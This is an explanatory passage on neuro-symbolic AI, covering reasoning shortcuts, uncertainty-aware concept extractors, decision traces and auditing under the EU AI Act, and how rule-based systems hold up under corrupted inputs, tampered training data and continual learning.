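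When people write the rules and the model only identifies concepts, its errors are at least easy to measure. If annotators check 300 randomly chosen images and find that the model is right about pedestrians in all of them, its error rate on similar images is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Such a model would identify concepts far better than those in the BDD-OIA experiments, but a car that misjudges 1% of scenes is still dangerous.

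Developers also have to keep later training from degrading concepts that an extractor has already learned. Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained an ordinary DeepProbLog extractor on annotated digits and many altered copies of them, then trained it on the sums in MNIST-EvenOdd. Its concept score was 0.55, compared with 0.96 for prototypes. An extractor that starts from a vision-language model could drift in the same way if developers fine-tune it on labels alone. They can avoid this by freezing the extractor or continuing to train it on annotated concepts.

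### Making the network show its doubts

A system that still has shortcuts can indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. Marconato and colleagues call a predictor *shortcut-aware* if it is confident about concepts that the rules and data determine and uncertain about the rest. In the driving task, it might be confident about green lights but uncertain whether an image shows a pedestrian or a red light. Ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors tend to be very confident about both kinds of concept, even when they are wrong.

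The common assumption that concepts are independent given the image prevents a network from representing this kind of uncertainty. In the XOR task, suppose the image shows a 1 followed by a 0, so the label is 1. A network trained only on labels has no way to determine whether the bits are (1, 0) or (0, 1), so it should give each pair a probability of 0.5. Under independence, it can only give each bit a probability of 0.5 of being a 1, which also assigns 0.25 to (0, 0) and 0.25 to (1, 1). The probability of the correct label falls to 0.5, and the loss rises from 0 to about 0.69. Training therefore pushes the network to favor one of the two pairs, even if it is the wrong one.

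The driving rule has a similar effect. If an extractor treats a red light and a pedestrian as independent, with probabilities $r$ and $q$, the probability of "stop" is $1 - (1-r)(1-q)$. This reaches 1 only if $r$ or $q$ is 1, so an extractor that fits a "stop" label perfectly must be certain of at least one of the two concepts. Emile van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that independence prevents shortcut awareness for most inference layers, according to a summary by Marconato and colleagues.

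A method called bears avoids this problem with an ensemble, usually of 5 to 10 concept extractors. Each one assumes independence, but an extra loss term trains them to learn different concepts that fit the same labels. Averaging their outputs preserves label accuracy, because every member gets the labels right, and the average is uncertain wherever the members disagree. In experiments, bears made systems more shortcut-aware than other standard ways of estimating a network's uncertainty.

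Suppose one member of the ensemble recognizes pedestrians and red lights correctly and another swaps them. Under the original rule, both stop for a pedestrian. Under the ambulance's rule, the first stops and the second goes, so the ensemble gives "go" a probability of 0.5. The ensemble still can't identify what is in the road, but the ambulance can respond to the uncertainty by slowing down or alerting a human. With a single network that swapped the concepts, it would drive on with full confidence.

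NeSyDM uses a single diffusion model instead of several models. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps, taking into account those already revealed. In the XOR example, it can reveal the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose the second to fit. Each step treats the concepts as independent, so existing inference methods still work, but the concepts in the final output can depend on each other. NeSyDM matched or outperformed bears on calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and on concept accuracy for inputs unlike the training data.

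Both methods require more computation than an ordinary predictor, and neither teaches the network the correct concepts. An ensemble can also be falsely confident if all its members learn the same shortcut. The extra loss term makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Developers can also use the uncertainty to decide what to annotate, by asking people to label the most uncertain concepts. With uncertainty from bears, this improved concepts with fewer annotations than using an ordinary predictor's confidence. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives a small example in which two annotations can be enough. A network must read four symbols as the digits 0 to 3, using each once, and the only other constraints are that the first and last add up to 3 and the middle two also add up to 3. Eight readings are possible. Labeling the first symbol as 0 leaves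 two, and labeling the second symbol leaves one.

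## Whether decisions can be traced and audited

The fourth premise of the argument for reliability is that people can trace each decision to concepts and rules. This premise combines three claims that need different evidence: a trace records the reasoning step faithfully, it explains how the network arrived at its concepts, and it helps a person judge or correct the system.

### What a trace contains

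Take the car whose extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. A trace of its decision could look like this:

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Concepts | Red light 0.90, pedestrian 0.20 |
| Rule | Stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light |
| Combinations that lead to "stop" | Red light only 0.72, both 0.18, pedestrian only 0.02 |
| Label | Stop, 0.92 |

An engineer can check the arithmetic and find out which concept mattered. Setting the red-light probability to 0 lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.20, so the car would go. Setting the pedestrian probability to 0 lowers it only to 0.90. The decision therefore depended on "red light".

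This trace is guaranteed to be faithful because the system computed the label by applying this rule to these numbers. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such records with tools like LIME and SHAP, which explain an ordinary network by fitting a simpler model to its behavior around one prediction. The resulting explanation may include a reason that played no part in the network's computation.

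A network trained with a penalty such as the semantic loss leaves no such trace. It might output "red light 0.90, pedestrian 0.20, stop 0.95", which looks similar, but it does not compute the stop value from the other two. If an engineer changes the red-light value to 0, the stop value stays the same. Marra and colleagues list access to the reasoning as one advantage of keeping the rules in the system after training.

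A faithful trace can still be too long to read. The full BDD-OIA task has 21 yes-or-no concepts, so a complete list of their combinations would have about two million entries. A log could keep only the most probable combinations, but it would then summarize the computation instead of recording it in full.

### A faithful record of the wrong concepts

The trace begins with the concept probabilities, so it cannot show where they came from. A car might have learned the shortcut of reporting pedestrians as red lights. If it stopped for a person on an otherwise empty road, its trace might list 0.98 for a red light and 0.01 for a pedestrian. As Marconato and colleagues point out, the explanation for the stop would then be a red light that isn't there.

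If the system stored the camera image, anyone who looked at it would see the mistake. But the car did the right thing, so an investigator who reviews only bad decisions would never open this record. Correcting the two concepts would not change the label.

Traces are more useful after an accident. If the ambulance with swapped concepts drives toward a pedestrian during an emergency, its log will list a red light, no pedestrian and "go". Comparing the log with the image shows that the error was in the extractor, not the rule. A plain network does not separate perception from rules in this way.

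Finding out why the extractor confuses the two takes other tools. Marra and colleagues suggest identifying the circuits inside the network that produce a concept, or training a more readable replacement model.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Most evidence on how people use concepts comes from *concept bottleneck models*, which are closely related to neuro-symbolic predictors. Both predict concepts first and then a label from the concepts, but concept bottleneck models learn the second step from data, usually as a weighted sum. Developers normally train the first step on concept annotations, which makes reasoning shortcuts less of a problem.

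Their traces can also mislead through *leakage*, in which the concept outputs carry information about the label that the concepts' names do not cover. Suppose a car's vocabulary has no concept for stalled trucks. The network could learn to output 0.05 for "red light" on a clear road and 0.15 when a truck blocks the lane. A reader would take both values to mean "no red light", but the learned second step can treat anything above 0.1 as a reason to stop. The car stops for the truck, and the trace lists "no red light", "no pedestrian" and "stop".

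*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to these soft values, as opposed to plain yes-or-no concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that supports the label "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage does not directly lower accuracy, so ordinary tests can miss it. The paper instead takes the $\ell$ concepts that are least correlated with the label and measures how well simple classifiers can predict the label from them:

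$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1(\text{from predicted concepts}) - F_1(\text{from true concepts}).$$

The true values of irrelevant concepts predict the label poorly, so if the model's values for those concepts predict it well, they must contain extra information, and the gap approaches 1. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define separate scores for leakage between concepts and labels and for leakage among concepts.

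Another test replaces all the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the second step uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should not fall. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ran this test on four kinds of model. Accuracy rose for three but fell sharply for the fourth, a label-free model, which relies on pretrained models instead of human annotations for its concepts. A person who corrected every concept in that model would therefore make its decisions less accurate.

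*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, rounding every concept to yes or no before predicting the label. In the truck example, 0.05 and 0.15 both become "no", which removes the hidden signal that made the car stop, so it hits the truck.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, it is unclear in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable. A partial explanation can still be useful, and human experts often give them too. This argument is reasonable for leaky models that assist a human expert, but weaker for audits, because an investigator needs to know whether the listed concepts account for the decision.

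Fixed rules block this kind of leakage. With the driving rule, a red-light probability of 0.15 gives "stop" a probability of only about 0.15, because the rule has no threshold that training could move. The system would stop for the truck only if the extractor assigned a high probability to a red light or a pedestrian. That would also be a mistake, but anyone comparing the trace with the image could see it.

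### When the rules are learned too

Some neuro-symbolic systems learn their rules from data along with the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues showed that both can then be wrong in ways that cancel out, which they call a *joint reasoning shortcut*. The model fits the labels perfectly, but its concepts and rules differ from the true ones by more than a change of names. (A system that swaps the names of two concepts and also swaps them in its rules makes the same decisions as the correct system, so this does not count.)

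A system that also has to learn the rules can go wrong in many more ways. The written driving rule allows 26 shortcuts. If the system must learn which of the four combinations mean "stop", 216 pairs of concept map and rule fit the labels. Eight of those are correct apart from the names of the concepts, which leaves 208 joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones for a small version of a task that asks whether the sum of two digits is odd.

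They tested several systems that learn their own rules. To score the learned rules separately, they fed them the true concepts and checked the resulting labels. All scores below are F1 scores.

| Task | System | Labels | Concepts | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | Concept bottleneck model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
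| | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Clevr scenes | Concept bottleneck model | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning, probabilistic version | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The concept bottleneck model had no concept annotations here. On the sums, which have no joint shortcuts, both systems learned the right concepts and rules. On the odd-or-even task, the rules did about as well as guessing. No system that learned its own rules scored above 0.5 for concepts on either of the last two tasks. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, scored 0.43 for concepts on the odd-or-even task. This was higher than the two systems in the table, so providing the rule helped but did not solve the problem.

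Learned rules can also be wrong but simple and plausible, which makes the error harder to catch in an audit. In one experiment, the training data contained every kind of digit pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit this data by classifying each digit only as odd or even and applying the rule "the sum is odd if the first digit is odd and the second is even". This rule is easy to read but wrong for every even-odd pair. The concept bottleneck model's label score was 0.99 on the kinds of pairs in the training data and 0.01 on the missing kind. Annotating all the concepts raised the score on the missing kind to 0.40, and also training the rule step on true concepts raised it to 0.97.

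### When people correct concepts

Marra and colleagues expect people to act on traces by correcting wrong concepts, which can fix a prediction and provide examples for further training. Many experiments simulate these corrections without people. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) took images from the 20 classes its model most often got wrong and added one correct concept to each image's description. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on flower photographs. But the researchers used the correct answer to choose the added concept, and a real user wouldn't have that answer.

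Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested corrections by real users. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a concept bottleneck model that diagnosed 70% of them correctly. They could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's diagnosis update. Seven doctors did so, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, a negligible difference in such a small group.

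In a second study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a similar model. On moves where players changed concepts, their agreement with the model rose from 77% before the changes to 83% after. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, and Furby and colleagues suspect that some players trusted the model too much. The changes often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's own answers, probably because the learned second step weighted the concepts differently from how people did.

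The largest of these studies is more encouraging. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had 363 people judge whether emails were fraudulent and 342 people tell two species of sparrow apart. The model was right on 80% of the items, and its explanations used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Participants' accuracy depended on how much help they received:

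| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the label. Seeing the concepts as well added 2 to 4 points, which was not statistically significant, and the best groups were only slightly more accurate than the model alone. At least for emails, though, the concepts did help when the model was wrong, which is when an audit would need them most. People who saw the concepts for a misclassified email were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

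The ability to change concepts had mixed effects. For sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues think corrections help most when the task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to see. A stripe on a bird's chest is easier to verify than time pressure in an email. More motivated participants may also have made more changes, though Bogani and colleagues doubt this explains the whole difference.

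About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Even in the sparrow study, participants changed only 33% of the wrong concepts (and 5% of the right ones). So a human reviewer who can read a trace may still miss most of the errors in it.

These results fit a broader pattern. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites an analysis of 370 experiments in which teams of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Scaraggi and colleagues argue that shared symbols could improve such teamwork, but they found few studies that tried using them.

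There is little evidence on neuro-symbolic predictors themselves. The three studies with people used models whose second step was learned, and none asked engineers or accident investigators to work from traces. Written rules might make corrections more useful, because a user can predict what a change will do. If someone changes "pedestrian" from no to yes, the driving rule always gives "stop". Experiments have yet to show whether people then find more errors. In a moving car, nobody has time to correct a concept before the car acts, so any benefit there would have to come from later reviews.

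### Frameworks for auditing

Guo and colleagues propose three requirements for an auditable system. *Verification* means proving that the system follows a rule, *traceability* means reconstructing the chain of reasoning behind a decision, and *correction* means fixing the system's behavior without retraining it from scratch. They want to close what they call the audit gap, which is that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST check whether a company has procedures for managing risk, but not whether individual decisions are correct.

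The survey found 195 records from 2020 to early 2026, of which 150 were eligible. To qualify, a paper had to propose or evaluate a neuro-symbolic design for at least one of the three requirements. The collection is therefore a good catalog of methods, but it can't show how often they succeed.

The requirements also depend on grounding to different degrees. A proof that outputs follow the rules needs no grounding. Traceability is only half met, because the symbolic trace omits how the system got from the image to the concepts. Whether correction depends on grounding varies with the rule. An engineer can safely lower a speed limit by changing one number, because the car measures its speed with a speedometer. The ambulance's exception for red lights is just as easy to add, but its safety depends on how well the extractor recognizes pedestrians.

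An auditor would also need ways to measure these properties. In *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2023), Agiollo and Omicini adapted the European Union's seven criteria for trustworthy AI to neuro-symbolic systems. They proposed measuring how much more transparent a system is than its neural parts alone, and extending the data quality criterion to cover the quality of the rules. They found existing metrics for accuracy, robustness and efficiency, but almost none for the other aspects.

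### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law will soon cover some audits. The AI Act sets duties for *high-risk* systems, which include safety components in transport infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, they apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that they mainly bought time.

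Cars are a special case. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Article 2(2) leaves vehicles to their own approval law, so most of the high-risk duties do not apply to them directly, though EU regulators must take the requirements into account when they write vehicle rules. A system that controls a city's traffic lights is a better example of what the Act covers. If it used written rules, its traces would help with some duties more than others:

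| Duty | What a symbolic trace adds | What the provider still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs (Article 12) | The concepts, rule and label behind each decision | Images, software versions and the actions of operators |
| Let users interpret the output (Article 13) | Readable reasons | Evidence that the concept names are accurate |
| Allow human oversight (Article 14) | Specific concepts and rules to question | Trained people with the time and means to step in |
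| Reach suitable accuracy (Article 15) | A way to separate perception errors from faulty rules | Measured error rates |
| Be robust (Article 15) | Very little, though an enforced rule still holds on unusual inputs | Tests in bad weather, with damaged cameras and under attack |

The EU AI Act's logging requirement is the closest match to a decision trace. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. But *Record-keeping*, an online guide for engineers, notes that the Act leaves the choice of what data to record to the provider's risk assessment, so an ordinary neural network with good logs could also comply. The Act separately requires technical documentation on data, training and testing, according to the European Commission's *Recital 71*, and a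 trace of one decision does not contain this information.

Logs that cover only the system may also be insufficient. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from the way people and AI work together, for example when it is unclear who should intervene. If the traffic system reports a possible pedestrian and two operators each assume the other is handling it, the concepts and rules in the log will not explain a resulting accident.

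For most of these duties, providers still lack official technical standards. A system that meets a harmonised EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The European Parliament's briefing lists only one such standard, on quality management, which appeared in October 2026. The others are still in development, so providers cannot yet look up how accurate a concept extractor must be or what a decision log should contain.

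## How constrained systems perform when conditions change

The argument for reliability concludes that a system with explicit rules stays dependable when conditions change. If the rules are true and the concepts settle the label, the chance of a correct label splits into two parts:

$$P(\hat{y} = y^*) = P(\hat{c} = c^*) + P\big(\hat{c} \neq c^* \text{ and } \beta_K(\hat{c}) = \beta_K(c^*)\big).$$

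$P(\hat{c} = c^*)$ is the chance that the extractor gets the concepts right, in which case a true rule always gives the right label. The other term covers cases where wrong concepts happen to lead to the right label, as when a car mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and stops.

A change in how images look mainly lowers the first term. New combinations of concepts or a new rule can also produce wrong labels where misidentified concepts had previously happened to give the right ones. The experiments mostly fit this pattern, though few measured concept accuracy as well as label accuracy.

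### Inputs that look different

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared plain networks with Scallop, the neuro-symbolic system that misdescribed leaves to fit a faulty rule. Both used the same kind of network for perception. Scallop received the last step, such as addition, as a program, while the plain networks had to learn it from examples. The study trained both on clean images, then tested them on images with fog, blur, rotation and other corruptions.

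| Task | Plain network, clean | Plain network, corrupted | Scallop, clean | Scallop, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 61.2% | 98.6% | 72.7% |
| Sum of three digits | 97.5% | 50.4% | 97.8% | 63.4% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 11.8% | 96.8% | 50.7% |
| How many of five digits are 3s or 4s | 97.5% | 70.4% | 98.5% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.2% | 62.1% | 70.8% | 55.4% |
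| Leaf species | 86.3% | 60.2% | 85.0% | 61.6% |

(The corrupted scores combine each model's clean accuracy with the share of it that the model lost. Scallop considers only the $k$ most probable explanations of a label, and these figures are for $k = 5$.)

Scallop does better on the digit tasks. Counting 3s and 4s is the fairest comparison because both models get about 98% right on clean images. The plain network had already failed to sum five digits on clean images, so that row is weak evidence about the effect of the shift.

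Scallop's own losses seem to come entirely from perception. If it reads each digit correctly with probability $p$ and its errors never cancel out, it gets a sum of $n$ digits right with probability $p^n$. Its clean scores on all three sums imply a $p$ of about 99.3%, and its corrupted scores imply a $p$ of 85 to 87%. These values are rough because the scores average over 15 corruptions, but they suggest that the addition adds no errors on either kind of image. The extractor is about 13 percentage points less accurate at reading a digit when images are corrupted, and a longer sum gives it more chances to misread one.

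The plain network probably loses more because corruption also disturbs the addition it has learned. Training through the rule may also have produced a better digit reader, but Richards and colleagues did not report digit accuracy.

Scallop's advantage disappears on photographs, where the rules contain no arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, Scallop predicted 11 concepts, such as "has wheels", and looked up which class they matched. It was about 6 points less accurate than the plain network on clean photographs and 4 to 7 points less accurate on corrupted ones, depending on $k$. One difficulty is that facts about a class are not always visible. A plane has wheels, but a photograph of it in flight may not show them. On corrupted images of leaves, Scallop was 1.4 points ahead at its best setting and behind at the other two, so the rules made no clear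 difference.

Differences in pronunciation are a more natural kind of variation. Richards and colleagues had Scallop recognize the sounds in 13 short spoken words and match them to written pronunciations. The accuracy gap between speakers from well-represented groups and speakers from groups with little training data was 6.5 points for the plain network. For Scallop, it was 2.6 points with $k = 20$ but 11.2 points with $k = 3$, so the benefit depended on the setting of $k$.

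Rules did not consistently protect against small input changes chosen to cause errors. On sums of three digits, such changes removed 18% of the plain network's accuracy but only 7% of the accuracy of Scallop, which uses rules. On the leaf and speech tasks, Scallop lost a larger share of its accuracy than the plain network did: 68 to 79% compared with 60% on leaves, and 81 to 87% compared with 66% on speech.

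The worst case was Pathfinder, a task about whether a path connects two dots in an image. Scallop was supposed to find the dots and trace the path between them. Because its concepts were readable, Richards and colleagues could plot them and see that it had learned a reasoning shortcut, switching a single dot on or off in the same region of every image to signal its answer. On ordinary images it was as accurate as the plain network, at about 73%. Under attack it lost 97 to 99% of its accuracy, compared with 71% for the plain network. A system whose answer depends on one dot is plausibly easier to fool, though the experiment does not prove that the shortcut caused the weakness.

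### The same rules with different perception

If robustness to noise depends on perception, changing the extractor should change robustness even when a program still does the reasoning. An experiment by Stein and colleagues tests this. They added 3% random noise to the images, not enough to make them hard for a person to read, and tested both specially trained systems such as Scallop and general-purpose models such as Gemini that supply concepts to a program.

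On two of the image benchmarks, the specially trained systems lost 21 and 11 points of accuracy, while the general-purpose models lost 6 points on each. On sums of five handwritten digits, the best specially trained system was 11 points ahead on clean images but fell behind once the researchers added noise. Its lead probably depended partly on peculiarities of the dataset. In one example, Gemini read an ambiguous digit as a 1, which is what it looks like, and got the sum wrong. Scallop read the digit as a 2, the official answer, and Stein and colleagues suspect Scallop had memorized the image.

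Rules can still improve predictions from noisy inputs if they exclude some of the errors. *Bayesian-Symbolic Integration for Uncertainty-Aware Parking Prediction* (2026) added artificial noise to the inputs and labels of a parking forecast. The most accurate method, with or without noise, used symbolic rules about context to refine a neural network's uncertain predictions. Noise reduced its accuracy less than that of the purely neural methods, which the study attributes to stable rules that limit the possible outputs. This result from outside the usual digit images is useful, but it provides little evidence about grounding because the forecast does not require a network to recognize named concepts in pictures.

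### Tampered training data

In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) compared DeepProbLog with plain networks under a harsher test, in which an adversary tampers with part of the training data to cause errors of its choice later. Both models used the same visual network and training procedure. The four tasks were addition, multiplication, matching items of clothing, and choosing a car's actions in computer-generated driving scenes.

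On unaltered images the two models were almost equally accurate, at about 98% on digits, 92% on clothing and 83% on driving. The rules protected DeepProbLog only when the adversary wanted an output that they excluded. In the driving task, for example, tampering could make the plain network output "go forward" and "stop" at the same time. DeepProbLog never produced this combination, because its rules forbid it. If the adversary wanted a permitted action, such as going forward, DeepProbLog was about as vulnerable as the plain network.

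The addition task shows why the amount of protection varies. In this version, the system reads one digit from an image and adds it to a known number. If the known number is 8, the total must lie between 8 and 17, which rules out a total of 3 but leaves nine wrong totals that a misreading could produce. When the adversary would accept any wrong answer, the rules gave little or no protection on most of the tasks.

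Corallo and colleagues also examined the extractor's internal representations and found that tampering had changed them even where the rules later blocked the adversary's intended output. The protection therefore came from the inference layer, and the extractor itself was no more resistant to tampering. The success measure for chosen errors counted how often the adversary got exactly the intended output, so a low score does not mean the outputs were correct. A car that avoids "forward and stop" might still choose the wrong action.

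Corallo and colleagues cite a study by Rafanelli and colleagues that found that rules helped under ordinary data and label noise. They also cite two systems, one for traffic signs and one for streams of events, whose rules helped against deliberate changes to the input. Engineers had written those rules as a defense for a specific task, so their success doesn't show that rules written for another purpose would work as well.

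### Larger problems

Rules transfer most clearly to larger versions of the same problem. In an early success, *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on small problems, such as sorting short lists, and the network then solved larger ones. It generalized perfectly on several tasks, including reasoning about family trees, finding shortest paths and stacking blocks.

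A rule such as "swap two numbers if the larger one comes first" applies to any two items, so it works the same way on a list of ten as on a list of fifty. A neural logic machine likewise applies the same learned operations to every object or group of objects. However, its inputs already state the objects' properties and relations, so it does not have to recognize anything in an image.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, added perception. Their system alternates between training the network and improving a set of logical rules, so that each guides the other. They trained it to add short numbers and tested it on longer ones. They also tested whether its policy could find the best move for any number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The system generalized better than the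 neural baselines on both tasks.

Column addition shows what such a system has to learn. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in column $i$, counted from the right, and $r_i$ the carry into that column. The digit to write down and the next carry are

$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + r_i) \bmod 10, \qquad r_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i + b_i + r_i}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

In column addition, each column has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases (two digits and a carry), and examples with short numbers can cover all of them. A system that handles these cases correctly can add numbers of any length. There is no comparable reason to expect a network that learns to map whole numbers directly to a total to succeed on lengths absent from its training data.

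Perception errors still limit accuracy. An extractor that reads 99% of digits correctly would read two 100-digit numbers without error only 13% of the time, which is close to CASPER's score on sums of that length.

Newer tests use language models. Stein and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash short stories and asked how two of the characters were related. Accuracy stayed high as the number of steps increased when Gemini extracted the relationships and a program combined them, but it was lower on the longer problems when Gemini did all the reasoning itself. Current models reason much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the difference is probably smaller now.

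*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) changed the content of problems instead of their size. It tested LINC, in which a language model translates text into logic and a theorem prover derives the answer. For all five language models, accuracy differed by less than 5% between the original problems and counterfactual versions with the same logic. Step-by-step reasoning without a prover was similarly stable for only three of the five. Stable accuracy can still be low if a system makes many mistakes on both versions.

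### Familiar concepts in new combinations

Even a correct rule may fail on new combinations if the concepts behind it are wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* tests this with DeepProbLog, which is given the rule for addition and learns to read handwritten digits in two stages. In the first stage, it trains only on the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. In the second, it trains on all the sums of two odd digits. The final test contains new combinations, such as an even digit plus an odd one.

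The sums in the second stage are enough to identify the odd digits, but the four in the first stage are not enough to identify the even ones. If the network reads 0 as some number $t$, the labels force it to read the others as

$$6 \to 6 - t, \qquad 4 \to 4 + t, \qquad 8 \to 8 - t, \qquad 2 \to 2 + t.$$

All the training sums are then correct for any $t$ from 0 to 5, but only $t = 0$ is the intended reading. With $t = 1$, the network reads a 4 as a 5. It still gets 4 + 6 right, because it reads the 6 as a 5 too. But given 4 + 3, it adds 5 and 3 and outputs 8. Any shortcut of this form gets every sum of an even and an odd digit wrong, even if the network reads all the odd digits perfectly.

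The experiment produced almost this result. Without concept annotations, DeepProbLog got only about 10% of the new combinations right, even when training replayed examples from the first stage. The rule still held in the test, and the digits and handwriting were familiar from training.

The same happened with computer-generated pictures of two objects. The task, called CLE4EVR, is to decide whether the objects have the same color, the same shape, both or neither. The system learns two new colors and two new shapes in each of five stages. Suppose it first learns to distinguish gray from red and later has to distinguish green from blue. It can reuse its old concepts by classifying green as gray and blue as red. It then judges every pair within each stage correctly, but if it is shown a gray object next to a green one, it reports that they have the same color.

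DeepProbLog got about 25% of new object combinations right, which is what guessing would achieve if the four answers were equally common. Its accuracy on the kinds of pairs it had trained on did not predict this result.

Systems fail in these cases but succeed on longer sums because of a difference in the training labels. The labels for the sums are enough to identify the digits, so a longer sum only requires the system to repeat what it already does correctly. The failures occur when several interpretations of the inputs fit the training labels but give different answers on new combinations.

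### Learning new tasks without losing old concepts

A deployed system may also have to learn new tasks after its initial training. Neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task overwrites what they learned from earlier ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* tested whether a fixed rule helps prevent this.

In one experiment, the systems learned to add handwritten digits in nine stages. The first stage contained only pairs that add up to 0 or 1, the next only those that add up to 2 or 3, and so on up to 16 or 17. Small digits therefore disappeared from the training data as larger ones arrived. The labels in this task are enough to identify the digits, so reasoning shortcuts were not a problem.

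DeepProbLog received the addition rule but no digit annotations. It was compared with a concept bottleneck model, which had to learn addition but received digit annotations for 10% of the examples. When trained on all the data at once, both models reached about 96% accuracy on the sums and 99% on the digits. When trained in stages with no protection against forgetting, both failed. DeepProbLog's accuracy fell to about 7% on both the sums and the digits, so the rule did not help it retain the ability to recognize digits.

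The rule became very useful once the systems could store and replay some old examples. DER, an existing replay method, also stores the earlier model's outputs. COOL, the paper's own method, stores the earlier model's concept probabilities. The final column below shows the square of the digit accuracy, which is roughly the addition accuracy expected if misread digits caused all the errors.

| System | Replay method | Digits | Sums | Expected if addition were perfect |
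|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | DER | 53.1% | 18.6% | 28% |
| | COOL | 78.1% | 38.0% | 61% |
| DeepProbLog | DER | 81.3% | 68.3% | 66% |
| | COOL | 84.5% | 71.9% | 71% |

DeepProbLog scores almost as high as its digit accuracy allows, while the concept bottleneck model with COOL still recognized most of the digits but had lost some of its ability to add them. This is the clearest evidence here that a written rule itself can help when conditions change. Extra annotations can't explain the result, because only the concept bottleneck model had them.

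Where the labels don't identify the concepts, replaying old labels is not enough. COOL therefore begins with a small number of annotated examples and then tries to keep the concepts stable. During later training, it adds a penalty over a batch $M$ of stored examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COOL}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(x, \tilde{q}, y) \in M} \Big[ \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(C \mid x) \,\|\, \tilde{q}\big) - \beta \log p_\theta(y \mid x; K) \Big].$$

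Here $\tilde{q}$ contains the earlier model's probabilities for the concepts in image $x$. The KL divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from them. The other term rewards predicting the correct label, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms.

A theorem explains why this should work. Suppose a model has learned several tasks and now learns task number $t$. Its average loss over all the tasks is at most

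$$\frac{1}{t}\,L_{\text{new}} + \frac{t-1}{t} \Big[ L_{\text{old}} + \gamma \sum_{x} \lVert p_\theta(C \mid x) - p_{\text{old}}(C \mid x) \rVert_1 \Big],$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $L_{\text{old}}$ is the earlier model's average loss on the old tasks, and the sum measures how much the concept probabilities have changed on old examples. The constant $\gamma$ depends on the model, the rules and the data. If the concepts do not drift, the model keeps its performance on the old tasks. This holds even if each task has a different rule, as long as both models give every correct label some probability.

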